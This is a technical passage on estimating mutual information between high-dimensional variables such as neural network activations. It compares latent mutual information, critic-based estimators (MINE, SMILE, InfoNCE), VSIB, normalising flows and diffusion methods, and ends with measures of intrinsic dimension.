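An encoder can also use Y during training. Gowri and colleagues do this in a method they call latent mutual information. Each variable has its own autoencoder, with a second decoder that learns to predict the other variable from the same code. The KSG estimator then measures the mutual information between the two codes.

### From lost information to prediction error

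Let Z = f(X) and W = g(Y) again be the codes. The derivation starts by compressing Y alone. Since I(X;Y) = h(X) − h(X|Y) and I(X;W) = h(X) − h(X|W), the term h(X) cancels and

I(X;Y) − I(X;W) = h(X|W) − h(X|Y)

The encoder does not affect h(X|Y), which is a property of the data, so lowering h(X|W) lowers the compression gap by the same amount. Likewise, a good code of X leaves as little uncertainty as possible about Y.

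Analyzing each variable separately is enough to bound the mutual information lost when both are compressed. Compressing X to Z and Y to W loses I(X;Y|Z) + I(Z;Y|W) in total. The first term is the loss from compressing X alone. Because Z is a function of X, the second term is at most I(X;Y|W), the loss from compressing Y alone. The total loss is therefore at most the sum of the two separate losses, and it is zero if both of them are zero.

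Conditional entropy is as hard to estimate as mutual information, so Gowri and colleagues minimise the squared error of a network that predicts X from W. Let X have d coordinates, and let MSE be the squared error averaged over coordinates and samples. Then

h(X|W) ≤ (d/2) · log(2πe · MSE)

1. The entropy of a vector is at most the sum of the entropies of its coordinates, so h(X|W) ≤ Σ h(Xᵢ|W).
2. A Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance, so h(Xᵢ|W) ≤ ½ log(2πe · vᵢ), where vᵢ is the average variance of Xᵢ that remains once W is known.
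3. No prediction from W can have a mean squared error below vᵢ, so the inequality still holds with the network's actual error in place of vᵢ.
4. The average of several logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, which turns the sum over coordinates into d times a single term.

The published theorem omits the factor d, so its right-hand side is ½ log MSE plus a constant. With the constant from its proof, (d/2) · log(2πe), this version is true when the MSE is at most 1 but can be false when the MSE is larger. The omission doesn't affect training, because the right-hand side decreases with the MSE in both versions.

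Even the correct bound can be loose. Suppose X and Y each have 1,000 coordinates of variance 1, all independent except for one coordinate of X and one of Y, which have a correlation of 0.9. A code of Y that keeps the correlated coordinate preserves all 1.2 bits, but it lowers the average error in predicting X only from 1 to 0.9992, and the bound falls by only 0.58 bits. A network trained on a limited sample could easily fail to achieve this 0.08% improvement.

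### Dependence that leaves the mean unchanged

The prediction with the lowest squared error is the mean of X given the code. If Y affects only the spread of X, this mean is the same for every code, so the encoder cannot reduce the cross-prediction error by keeping information about Y.

For example, let the pair (X,Y) be (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) or (0,−1) with equal probability. If Y is 0, X is either 1 or −1. If Y is 1 or −1, X is 0. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit. But the mean of X is 0 for every value of Y, so the best prediction is always 0, and its error is the same whether the code contains all of Y or none of it. The same holds for predicting Y from X.

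Gowri and colleagues described this weakness and tested it on two continuous distributions. In the first, X and Y are the coordinates of a random point near a circle. In the second, their correlation is 0.9 for half the samples and −0.9 for the other half. They drew 1,000 samples, limited each code to one number, and added more and more independent Gaussian coordinates to each variable. The added coordinates don't change the true mutual information, but they compete for space in the code. Cross-prediction cannot help here, so the method reduces to two separate autoencoders.

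Its estimates quickly fell towards zero, as did those of the three methods that worked on the uncompressed vectors: KSG, MINE and InfoNCE (a critic-based estimator that compares each true pair with mismatched ones). All the estimates were close to zero before the vectors had ten coordinates. The estimators also disagreed when there were no extra coordinates, so part of the difficulty comes from estimation, not compression.

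### The algorithm

1. Split the N sample pairs at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, train two encoders and four decoders. Two decoders reconstruct each variable from its own code, and the other two predict each variable from the other's code.
3. Encode the second half.
4. Run KSG with k = 3 on these codes.

Training minimises the sum of the four errors, each divided by the number of coordinates it covers:

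loss = (1/d_X) · E[‖X − D₁(Z)‖² + ‖X − D₂(W)‖²] + (1/d_Y) · E[‖Y − D₃(W)‖² + ‖Y − D₄(Z)‖²]

D₁ and D₃ are ordinary decoders, and D₂ and D₄ are cross-predicting decoders. Each code has eight numbers by default. Every encoder and decoder has three hidden layers, and the cross-predicting decoders randomly switch off half their units at each training step, a standard way to reduce memorisation. Gowri and colleagues use the same settings for all their main tests because they want an estimator that works without tuning.

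The second half of the data does have some influence on training. According to the *Quick start guide* for latentmi, the authors' Python library, KSG runs on the validation samples, and the loss on those samples also determines when training stops. But choosing among at most 300 versions of the encoders is far less likely to fit coincidences in the samples than fitting the encoders' weights to them would be. In the guide's test with the samples of X shuffled to break any link with Y, all ten estimates are within 0.023 bits of zero.

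After training, the cross-predicting decoders' error on each coordinate can also show where the dependence lies. For pairs of images of the same digit, Gowri and colleagues mapped this error pixel by pixel to see which pixels reveal the digit. However, low error does not always indicate dependence, because the outermost pixels are nearly constant and so are easy to predict without any information from the other image.

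### Tests on Gaussian vectors

The main benchmark uses 2,000 samples of Gaussian vectors X and Y with 10 to 5,000 coordinates. One to nine coordinates of X each correlate with a partner in Y, and the true mutual information lies between 0 and 2 bits. Latent mutual information was the most accurate of the four methods in 83% of settings and the best at ranking data sets by their true mutual information in 87%. The other three failed almost completely above 100 coordinates, whereas latent mutual information remained stable up to 5,000. Its accuracy fell as the number of correlated pairs rose.

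In the sample-size test described earlier, KSG failed with 13 or more coordinates, MINE with 25 or more, and InfoNCE with 37 or more. Latent mutual information never needed more than 4,000 samples to come within 0.1 bits of the true value, even with 50 coordinates. When every coordinate belonged to a dependent pair, all the methods did so badly that Gowri and colleagues raised the permitted error to 0.4 bits, and latent mutual information no longer had an advantage.

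These results depend on how the researchers filled the remaining coordinates. Gowri and colleagues' preprint describes them as independent noise, but the sampling procedure in its appendix, which the published version also uses, makes only half of them noise. The other half are exact copies of the dependent coordinates. In addition, the dependent coordinates have a variance of 6 in X and 3.5 in Y, compared with 1 for the noise. (The printed procedure gives 3/5 for Y, but this must be a misprint, since the formula for the covariance uses 3.5.)

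With one dependent pair and 1,000 coordinates, the shared signal therefore accounts for about 86% of the variance in X and 78% in Y. The first principal component of each vector would capture this signal, and so would an autoencoder trained on each variable separately. The benchmark shows that latent mutual information can handle thousands of coordinates when the shared signal dominates both vectors. It doesn't test the case that Gowri and colleagues use to motivate the method, in which a single dependent pair is hidden among thousands of independent coordinates.

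The copies also change the meaning of the KSG result. KSG measures the distance between two vectors by their largest coordinate difference, which copies cannot alter, so 13 coordinates, six of them copies, give the same distances as the seven distinct ones. This means KSG failed with only six coordinates of noise.

The worked example in latentmi's guide is easier still. Each vector has 100 coordinates, all multiples of a single number, with no noise. From 10,000 samples, the library estimates 0.433 bits, and the true value is 0.404.

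### Benchmarks made from labelled data

To test the method on real data with known mutual information, Gowri and colleagues resampled labelled data sets. They drew pairs of binary labels with a chosen correlation, then replaced each label with a random item with that label, such as an image of a handwritten 0 or 1. If 0 and 1 are equally common and the paired labels agree 80% of the time, the labels share 0.28 bits of information, and so do the images.

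This follows from applying the data processing inequality twice. The images are linked only through their labels, so they cannot share more information than the labels do. If each image also determines its label, the labels cannot share more information than the images do, so the two amounts are equal.

If the images X and Y don't fully determine their labels L_X and L_Y, the images can share less information than the labels do, by at most H(L_X|X) + H(L_Y|Y). Gowri and colleagues checked that a linear classifier identifies the labels of new items with over 98% accuracy. By Fano's inequality, 98% accuracy limits each of these terms to 0.14 bits, so the true mutual information could be up to 0.28 bits below the nominal value. The actual difference is probably much smaller, since a better classifier could resolve some of the remaining cases.

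They made 200 data sets of 5,000 samples each from 784-pixel images of the digits 0 and 1. They made another 200 from 4,402 samples of protein embeddings, which are vectors of 1,024 numbers produced by a protein language model. Each protein was labeled by its species, either a bacterium or a plant. True mutual information ranged from 0 to 1 bit. Latent mutual information was consistently close to the true value for both images and proteins. KSG on the uncompressed vectors ranked the data sets well but gave values that were too low, by different amounts for images and proteins. The critic-based estimates varied widely on the images and were nearly always zero on the proteins.

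The last result doesn't seem to be due to a poor choice of critic. The critics had only two small hidden layers, but larger critics did no better on Gaussian data, and critics as complex as the encoders failed entirely on the images. Foresti and colleagues also describe a plain InfoNCE critic as impractical in high dimensions.

Resampled data are more realistic than the Gaussian vectors in that each vector contains a lot of variation unrelated to the other. For example, two images of a zero differ in slant, thickness and shape. But the label is easy to find, because zeros and ones form well-separated clusters, as do the two species. An autoencoder trained on each variable alone would probably keep such a prominent difference. A harder test would use a label that accounts for little of the variance, like some of the truth directions in Llama.

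### Dependence with more dimensions than the code

Gowri and colleagues state that the method fails when the dependence has more dimensions than the code. In one test, X and Y shared 1 bit, spread equally over four pairs, and the estimate from two-number codes was 0.30 bits. Linear codes that keep two of the four pairs share 0.5 bits, so even a perfect estimator would have given only half of the total. The default eight-number codes are limited in the same way. If 1 bit is spread equally over 50 Gaussian pairs, the best linear codes of that length share only 0.16 bits.

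The output does not show when such a loss has occurred, which can matter when a conclusion rests on comparing two estimates. Gowri and colleagues studied blood stem cells from mice, using the activity of 1,000 genes in each cell. Sister cells were separated on day 2 and developed in different wells until day 6. If a cell's gene activity on day 2 contained everything the sisters had in common, then by the data processing inequality, the sisters on day 6 could not share more information with each other than either shares with the day-2 state. The estimates were 0.98 bits between sisters and 0.31 bits between day 2 and day 6. The researchers concluded that gene activity on day 2 misses something that influences a cell's fate.

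If the estimate of 0.98 bits is too low, the argument is stronger. But the argument would fail if compression had removed more than 0.67 bits from the comparison between day 2 and day 6. A loss that large is less likely to be the explanation because earlier work with other methods reached the same conclusion.

### Training on an estimate of mutual information instead

Gowri and colleagues also tried two variants that replace cross-prediction with a critic. The critic computes a MINE or InfoNCE estimate of the mutual information between the codes, I(Z;W), and they trained the autoencoders to increase this estimate while keeping the reconstruction errors low. This objective targets the compression gap more directly, because I(Z;W) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

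On the Gaussian benchmark, both variants did slightly worse than cross-prediction, and their accuracy fell faster as the number of dependent pairs grew. They did better on the circle and the mixture of two correlations, because a critic can detect a change in spread that squared error does not capture, but they still failed with eight extra coordinates. Gowri and colleagues recommend these variants for data in which one variable may not affect the mean of the other.

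After a critic has been used to train the codes, a different estimator can provide the final estimate. In a test with 100 coordinates, 5,000 samples and a true mutual information of 1 bit, Gowri and colleagues trained codes with InfoNCE and applied both KSG and InfoNCE to them after every pass through the data. Averaged over 100 trials, the KSG estimate quickly reached the true value, whereas the InfoNCE estimate rose slowly and levelled off below it. Since both estimators used the same codes, the shortfall was an estimation error.

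### Does the method compress each variable independently?

The loss function of latent mutual information requires the encoder of X to help predict Y and the encoder of Y to help predict X. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman are therefore only partly right to object that the method reduces the two variables independently and so can miss a signal they share.

However, each term in the loss depends on the code of X or the code of Y but not both, so what one encoder keeps has no effect on what the other keeps. This is harmless if both codes are long enough, but if they are too short, the encoders may keep different parts of the dependence. Suppose X and Y consist of 16 equally strong pairs of coordinates with equal variance, and each linear encoder can keep eight coordinates. If both encoders keep coordinates from the same eight pairs, the codes share half of the mutual information. If one encoder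 uses the first eight pairs and the other uses the last eight, the codes share nothing, yet the loss is the same. A critic's score would distinguish the two cases because it depends on both codes.

Variation that belongs to only one variable is another problem, and cross-prediction only reduces it. Suppose X and Y each have one shared coordinate, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between the two, and eight private coordinates with variance 10. If the code of X keeps the shared coordinate, the squared error falls by 1 for X and by 0.81 for Y, a total of 1.81. Keeping a private coordinate instead lowers the total by 10. The best linear encoders with eight numbers therefore fill both codes with private coordinates and lose all 1.2 bits of mutual information. Without cross-prediction, keeping the shared coordinate would lower the error by only 1, but even with it, the shared coordinate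 would displace only a private coordinate with variance below 1.81.

This problem can affect language model activations, because their directions of largest variance often have little to do with Y. Gowri and colleagues standardised their protein embeddings and cut off values beyond ±10, which would also limit the effect of massive activations. But as with PCA, standardising doesn't help when a private signal is repeated across many coordinates.

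The encoders favor the private signals because of the two reconstruction terms, but the derivation justifies only cross-prediction. Without the reconstruction terms, encoding a private direction would not lower the loss, and the encoder of X in the example would keep the shared coordinate. However, the encoders would then have nothing to learn from when Y changes only the spread of X and X changes only the spread of Y, as on the circle, where only reconstruction keeps the codes informative.

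## Networks that learn the codes and the estimate together

Latent mutual information first trains the codes and then estimates mutual information with a separate method. A critic can do both at once if its score for each pair of vectors depends only on their short codes. Training the critic then also trains the encoders, and its scores give the estimate.

### From scores to an estimate

Let T(x,y) be the score that a critic gives to a pair. A formula by Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan turns such scores into mutual information:

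I(X;Y) = max over T of { E_true[T(X,Y)] − ln E_shuffled[e^T(X,Y)] }

The first average is over true pairs, and the second is over shuffled pairs, whose x and y come from different samples. The best critic is the logarithm of p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)), plus any constant. Every other critic gives a lower value.

In the earlier example of the neuron and the questions, "on" with a question and "off" with another input each occur 1.6 times as often as they would under independence, and the other two combinations occur 0.4 times as often. The best scores are therefore ln 1.6 = 0.47 and ln 0.4 = −0.92. The first average is 0.8 · 0.47 − 0.2 · 0.92 = 0.19 nats and the second term is zero, so the estimate is correct. A cruder critic with scores of 1 and 0 gives 0.18 nats.

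**MINE** trains a network to maximise this formula, with sample averages in place of the exact ones. Its main fault is high variance, because a few rare pairs with huge scores can dominate the second average. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that even with a perfect critic, the average of e^T over n shuffled pairs has a variance of at least (2^I − 1)/n, where I is in bits. The true average is 1, but with 128 pairs the standard deviation is at least 0.34 when I is 4 bits and at least 2.8 when I is 10 bits. The estimate is also not a reliable lower bound, as Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*. An imperfect critic lowers the estimate, but the logarithm of a noisy average also tends to be too low, and subtracting it raises the estimate. The original MINE paper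 claimed that a moderate number of samples guarantees accuracy, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof.

**SMILE**, which Song and Ermon introduced, limits the scores in the second average to between −τ and τ. This caps the variance at (e^τ − e^−τ)²/4n, however large the mutual information is. (The published theorem omits the square.) However, SMILE can overestimate mutual information. Suppose X and Y are identical and take 1,024 equally likely values, so they share 10 bits. A perfect critic scores every true pair at ln 1,024 = 6.9. With τ = 5, the first average uses the full 6.9 but the second uses only 5, so SMILE returns 12.7 bits even with unlimited samples.

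**InfoNCE** compares each true pair with the other pairs in a batch of K samples:

I_InfoNCE = average over i of ln [ e^T(xᵢ,yᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,yⱼ) ) ]

The estimate has low variance, and Poole and colleagues proved that its expected value never exceeds the true mutual information for any fixed critic. But the sum in the denominator includes the true pair, so the ratio cannot exceed the batch size K, and the estimate cannot exceed log K. For a batch of 128, this ceiling is 7 bits. Doubling the batch raises the ceiling by one bit but quadruples the number of pairs to score. A critic trained on small batches can be applied to a larger one, so only the final estimate needs a large batch.

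### Critics as compressors

Many critics have the form T(x,y) = f(g(x), h(y)). If g and h return short codes Z and W, the scores depend only on the codes, so the Donsker–Varadhan formula cannot give more than I(Z;W). Raising its value therefore favours codes that share more information, regardless of how well they reconstruct the inputs. In the earlier example with one shared coordinate and eight stronger private ones, encoding the shared coordinate would raise the value, but encoding a private one would not. The two encoders also learn to retain matching parts of the dependence.

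A *separable* critic uses the dot product of the two codes as its score, while a *concatenated* critic feeds x and y together into a single network. Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, note that only the separable critic has an explicit bottleneck, so a concatenated critic has no code length to vary. Separable critics also need less computation. For a batch of 128, they take 256 passes through a network, one for each x and each y, while a concatenated critic takes 16,384, one for each combination of x and y.

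However, a dot product restricts how the two codes can interact. In tests by Poole and colleagues on vectors with 20 coordinates, concatenated critics were generally more accurate for estimators related to MINE, while the choice of critic mattered less for InfoNCE. Gulati and colleagues combine the two designs in a hybrid critic, which applies a small network to a pair of short codes.

### A protocol for limited data

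Poole and colleagues tested their estimators with a fresh batch at every training step, so their critics could not memorise samples. With a fixed data set, a critic can learn coincidences and push its estimate far above the true value. Abdelaleem and colleagues propose the following protocol for this case:

1. Start with InfoNCE and a separable critic. If the estimate levels off near the logarithm of the batch size, use a larger batch or switch to SMILE, preferably in the probabilistic version described below.
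2. Set aside a held-out batch, and train the critic on the remaining pairs for up to 100 passes. After each pass, compute the estimate on both the training pairs and the held-out pairs.
3. Find the pass at which the smoothed held-out estimate peaks, and record the *training* estimate from that pass.
4. Split the data into γ equal parts that do not overlap, for γ = 1 to 10. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each part.
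5. Increase the code length until the estimates stop rising.
6. Fit the curve a₀ + a₁γ + a₂γ² to the estimates. If |a₂/a₁| is above 0.1, drop the largest γ and fit again. If this leaves only values up to γ = 5, report that the estimate is unreliable.
7. Otherwise, fit a straight line and report its value at γ = 0, with a prediction interval. The points should scatter evenly around the line.

Each part contains N/γ samples, so γ = 0 stands for unlimited data. For example, if the full data set gives 3.7 bits, halves give 3.4 and thirds give 3.1, the line through these estimates reaches 4.0 bits at γ = 0. This extrapolation corrects for a bias inversely proportional to the number of samples, but it cannot recover information that the critic would miss with any number of samples.

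#### Is it safe to report a training estimate?

Abdelaleem and colleagues report the mutual information estimate from the training data, which would be a mistake in most of machine learning. They argue that it is acceptable here because the aim is to estimate a property of the distribution, not to predict new cases. They use the held-out pairs only to decide when to stop training, which is when the held-out estimate peaks. Before the peak, the critic has learned too little of the dependence. After it, the critic mostly memorises, and the held-out estimate collapses while the training estimate keeps rising past the true value without any visible break.

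They argue mathematically that a critic fitted to one sample does at least as well on that sample as a critic fitted to another sample of the same size, so the held-out estimate is lower on average than the training estimate. If the trained critic is also close to the best possible one, the held-out estimate tends to be too low.

This justifies distrusting the held-out estimate as a final answer, but it doesn't show that the training estimate is correct. With InfoNCE, the held-out estimate is a lower bound on average, apart from a small bias from choosing the peak. The training estimate has no such guarantee, and is accurate only if the excess from fitting coincidences roughly cancels the shortfall from an imperfect critic. This happened in most of their tests, but it may not happen with other data. Publishing both estimates would show how much the result depends on which one is used.

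A straight line at step 6 doesn't prove accuracy either. Abdelaleem and colleagues applied the protocol to GAN-DIME, another critic-based estimator, on data with 4 bits of mutual information. With 16,384 samples, the line was nearly straight and gave 3.51 ± 0.06 bits. They write that the protocol detects this bias, but it shows only when the estimate is compared with the known true value. With 256 samples, the estimate was 1.14 ± 0.15 bits and still passed the curvature test. The only warning was that the line ran above the points at large γ.

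### Probabilistic critics

To reduce memorisation, Abdelaleem and colleagues add noise to the codes. They call this approach the variational symmetric information bottleneck (VSIB). For each input, the encoder returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every code coordinate, and the code is a random draw from that Gaussian. Training minimises

R_X + R_Y − β · I_est(Z;W)

where I_est is the InfoNCE or SMILE estimate for the codes. R_X is the average over samples of

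½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

with the sum over the coordinates of the code, and R_Y is the same for Y. This penalty is zero if every input gets μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case the code contains no information. It grows as the codes of different inputs become easier to tell apart, and it is an upper limit on the information that a code has about its own input.

In the experiments, β is 512, so the penalty has little weight. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.01 with μ = 0 adds 4.1 nats to the penalty, but an increase of 0.008 nats in the estimate is enough to offset this. Noise in the codes can only lower their true mutual information, so the method slightly increases the compression gap to reduce the estimation error.

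The benefit appeared at high mutual information. At 8 bits, SMILE alone overestimated strongly as the sample grew, while SMILE with VSIB stayed close to the true value with about 100 samples or more. InfoNCE remained near its ceiling of 7 bits with or without VSIB. At 4 bits, all four versions were accurate with a few hundred samples.

### Tests on synthetic data

For their main test, Abdelaleem and colleagues drew ten pairs of correlated Gaussian numbers with 4 bits of mutual information in total. Two fixed random networks turned each side's ten numbers into a 500-coordinate vector. The table gives the estimates in bits.

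| Method | 256 samples | 16,384 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol with InfoNCE | 4.1 ± 0.2 | 3.7 ± 0.1 |
| GAN-DIME | 1.14 ± 0.15 | 3.51 ± 0.06 |
| Latent mutual information | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| MINDE (a diffusion method) | failed | 131 |

KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits on the uncompressed vectors. The result from 256 samples is impressive, although the stopping rule also used a held-out batch of 128 pairs. With 64 times as many samples, the protocol's estimate was worse, and its error bar no longer included the true value.

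The test also favours short codes, because all 500 coordinates are noiseless functions of the same ten numbers. When the 4 bits were spread over 100 underlying pairs instead of ten, InfoNCE recovered only some of the 4 bits, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 underlying pairs, its estimate stayed far below the true value.

A second test used the 40 data sets of a standard benchmark by Czyż and colleagues (2023), with up to 50 coordinates per vector. Abdelaleem and colleagues trained on 9,000 samples and held out 1,000. Their estimates were usually at least as accurate as those of ordinary InfoNCE. For example, for two 50-coordinate Gaussian vectors that share 1.62 nats, they obtained 1.60 ± 0.03, compared with 1.4 for ordinary InfoNCE.

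The reliability check did less well. It flagged six of the 40 results, all within 0.04 nats of the true value, but passed the results with the largest errors. On two data sets built by twisting Gaussian vectors into spirals, the protocol gave estimates of 0.69 ± 0.04 and 0.64 ± 0.04 nats, although the true value was 1.02 in both cases. According to the paper's text, the curvature test identified the critic as too small for the spirals, but in its table both fits met the criterion.

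Increasing the critic from 16 to 256 units per hidden layer solved the problem. The estimates rose to 0.99 ± 0.05 and 1.04 ± 0.08, and the subsampling check now flagged the second one. Repeating an estimate with a larger critic therefore revealed an error that subsampling had missed.

### Tests on images

In the noisy MNIST test, X is a rotated and rescaled 784-pixel image of a digit, and Y is a different image of the same digit, also 784 pixels, with a random amount of cloud-like noise. The images share only the digit's identity, so their mutual information is at most log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. From 16,384 samples, the protocol gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. A kink in the plot against γ suggested that the estimates would be too low with fewer than about 4,000 samples. This test is harder than the synthetic one because most of the variation in each image is unrelated to the other image.

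For the CIFAR test, Abdelaleem and colleagues paired colour photographs of the same class, each with 3,072 numbers. When they trained ResNet-20 encoders from scratch, the estimates were still rising at the largest sample sizes, around 50,000. When they instead trained only a small network on top of a pretrained ResNet-20, the estimates stabilised quickly at about 3 bits for CIFAR-10 and 4 bits for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

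They describe these values as an empirical upper limit on the mutual information of the images. However, the pretrained features are functions of the images and may have lost information, so by the data processing inequality their mutual information is a lower limit on that of the images. The pretrained network had also learned to recognise the classes that the pairs share, and a researcher who doesn't know what two groups of activations have in common would not have such an encoder.

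The shortfall for CIFAR-100 also has more than one possible cause. The maximum is log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, and Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute the shortfall to similar-looking classes. But a batch of 128 contains on average more than one other image of the same class, and InfoNCE cannot distinguish these images from the true partner. Even if the classes were distinct, a perfect critic would give an estimate of only about 6.0 bits.

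Foresti and colleagues conclude from their CIFAR tests that compressing data beforehand helps even critics, which in theory could learn the compression themselves. Critics were still accurate to within 0.05 nats with codes of 512 numbers, rather than the 16 described earlier. For critics, the quality of the features seems to matter more than their number.

### Estimators that do not shorten the vectors

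#### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is an invertible network that transforms a vector without reducing its dimension. One can train a flow for X and another for Y so that their outputs are jointly Gaussian, then compute the mutual information from the outputs' covariance matrix. The flows lose no information, so there is no compression gap.

Abdelaleem and colleagues object that flows keep every coordinate and so need as many samples as any other estimate in the full space. That objection is too strong if the reshaped vectors are jointly Gaussian. A covariance matrix for K coordinates has about K²/2 distinct entries, far fewer than the exponential number of cells needed to learn an arbitrary density. The Gaussian assumption then makes the problem manageable, much as short codes do in other methods.

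The estimate is wrong when the dependence doesn't have the assumed form. Foresti and colleagues bound this error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the true distribution of the reshaped pair and the assumed one. In Song and Ermon's tests, a flow-based estimator was the best on Gaussian data but did poorly after they cubed one of the variables. Long activation vectors are difficult even under the Gaussian assumption. The joint covariance matrix of two vectors of 4,096 coordinates has over 33 million distinct entries, and when it is estimated from fewer than 8,192 samples, it contains false perfect correlations, as in CCA.

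#### Diffusion models

Diffusion models are networks that learn to remove noise from data. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MMG*, use them to estimate mutual information by asking how much Y helps to remove noise from X:

I(X;Y) = ½ ∫ [error without Y − error with Y] ds

Here s is the signal-to-noise ratio, from zero to infinity, and the errors are the lowest possible mean squared errors in recovering X. If X and Y are standard Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9, the errors at s = 1 are 0.50 without Y and 0.16 with it. Integrating the difference over all s gives the correct 1.2 bits. MINDE is based on a similar comparison.

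These estimators have no ceiling at log K. Foresti and colleagues tested MINDE on 100,000 samples of Gaussian vectors with 64 coordinates and 128 nats of mutual information, and its estimate was about 100 nats. But when they transformed each coordinate to have a uniform distribution, which leaves the mutual information unchanged, the estimate fell to about 50 nats.

Whether diffusion avoids the sampling problem is disputed. Foresti and colleagues prove that the number of samples MINDE needs grows only in proportion to the number of coordinates of X, if the function the network must learn is not too steep. They stress that much of the difficulty lies in meeting this condition. For a single Gaussian pair, the steepness at low noise grows like e^(2I), so it is about 22,000 at 5 nats of mutual information.

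The function is also steep when the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, because there are almost no data a small step off the surface. This may explain why MINDE estimated 131 bits instead of 4 in the 500-coordinate test by Abdelaleem and colleagues. Activations may cause the same problem if they lie near such a surface.

A diffusion model must learn all the variation in X, including variation unrelated to Y, whereas a critic needs to learn only the dependence between X and Y. On the ResNet features with 512 coordinates, MINDE failed numerically. On 50,000 pairs of uncompressed digit images that shared 5 nats through their brightness, its error was 0.9 nats, compared with 2.3 for MINE. Diffusion is therefore most promising when mutual information is high and samples are plentiful, but a critic with short codes is the safer choice when samples are few and much of the variation is unrelated.

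## How many dimensions to keep

An encoder's code must be long enough to preserve the dependence between X and Y, but short enough for the estimator to work with the available samples. Common choices, such as keeping enough principal components to explain 95% of the variance or using eight numbers per code, are only conventions. The number of dimensions the activations occupy can also be a poor guide, because it can be very different from the code length that preserves mutual information.

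### Ambient, intrinsic and dependence dimension

The ambient dimension of a set of activations X is the length of its vectors, such as 4,096. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe locally where the vectors lie. Both are properties of X alone. The dependence dimension is the smallest code length at which encoders can compress both X and Y without losing any mutual information between them, so it is a property of the pair.

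This last definition makes sense only if the encoders must be continuous, as neural networks usually are. Otherwise a single number would always be enough, because it could interleave the digits of several numbers, turning 0.12 and 0.34 into 0.1324. A nearest-neighbour estimator could not use such a code, because nearly identical vectors could get very different values.

None of the three dimensions determines another. A circle in the plane has an ambient dimension of 2 and an intrinsic dimension of 1, since one angle specifies a point. But as noted earlier, no continuous one-number code is one-to-one on the circle. The difference between the codes of a point and its opposite reverses sign as the point moves halfway round, so it must be zero somewhere on the way, where two opposite points share a code. If Y is the same point after a small random turn, a continuous code that loses no information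 about Y therefore needs two numbers, so the dependence dimension is higher than the intrinsic dimension.

How much information a one-number code loses depends on which points of the circle it gives the same value. The horizontal coordinate gives each point in the upper half the same value as the point directly below it. If Y records which half the point is in, this code loses the whole bit. A better code rises steadily over 99% of the circle and returns to its starting value over the last 1%. Two points can still share a value, but a yes-or-no variable recording whether the point is in the last 1% distinguishes them. The loss is at most the entropy of that variable, 0.08 bits. Hassler Whitney proved that for a smooth surface of intrinsic dimension d, some code of 2d numbers loses nothing.

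The dependence dimension can also be far lower than the other two. Let X have ten independent coordinates, each symmetric around zero, and let Y be the product of their signs. X fills all ten dimensions, but the product of the coordinates themselves is a continuous one-number code with the same sign as Y, so it keeps the full bit of information about Y. If nine coordinates have variance 1 and the tenth has variance 0.01, PCA with nine components keeps 99.9% of the variance and drops the tenth coordinate. Whatever the other nine are, the tenth is equally likely to be positive or negative, which makes Y equally likely to be either sign. The nine-number code therefore has no information about Y.

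### Estimating intrinsic dimension

When samples lie on a curve, doubling the radius of a ball around a point doubles the number of samples inside. On a surface the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^d. Most estimators of intrinsic dimension measure this growth from the distances between neighbouring samples.

The estimator that Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel proposed in 2004 uses the k nearest neighbours of a sample x. Let T_j be the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour. The estimate at x is

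d(x) = 1 / [ the average of ln(T_k/T_j) over j = 1, …, k−1 ]

The reasoning assumes that the density is constant out to the k-th neighbour, which lies at distance T_k. Each of the k − 1 nearer neighbours then lies within a distance uT_k with probability u^d, where d is the dimension and u is between 0 and 1. If T_j is the distance to the j-th neighbour, ln(T_k/T_j) therefore averages 1/d over the nearer neighbours, and the inverse of that average estimates d. Averaging these estimates over all samples gives a single figure.

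TwoNN uses only the two nearest neighbours of each sample. The ratio T₂/T₁ exceeds a value t with probability t^(−d), which gives

d = N / Σ ln(T₂/T₁)

where the sum runs over all N samples. The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a curve, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred. In high dimensions the estimate therefore depends on very small differences between distances.

These formulas are exact only for infinitely small neighbourhoods, and real samples are too sparse for that. Halving the typical distance between neighbours in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many samples, or about a thousand times as many for d = 10 and a billion for d = 30. In high dimensions even the nearest neighbours are far apart and the density varies between them, so the estimated dimension is usually too low. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026)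 shows that the shortfall grows steeply with the true dimension. Gulati and colleagues cite a 1992 warning that estimates from realistic sample sizes tend to level off at about 6 or 7.

Noise, by contrast, raises the estimated dimension. If all 500 coordinates of a vector contain independent noise, the data really are 500-dimensional at distances smaller than the noise. One remedy is to estimate the dimension at larger distances. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. The first is to run TwoNN on a thinned sample, in which neighbours are farther apart, but this discards data. The second, GRIDE, keeps every point and compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th. On a noisy plane in three dimensions, GRIDE approached the correct value of 2 faster and more steadily than TwoNN.

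### The participation ratio

A simpler measure uses only the variances λᵢ along the principal components:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

This participation ratio is 1 if one component has all the variance, and d if d components share it equally. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) applies it to the residual stream and interprets it as a number of equally active dimensions. The ratio does not account for curvature, so it is 2 for a circle, which is one-dimensional.

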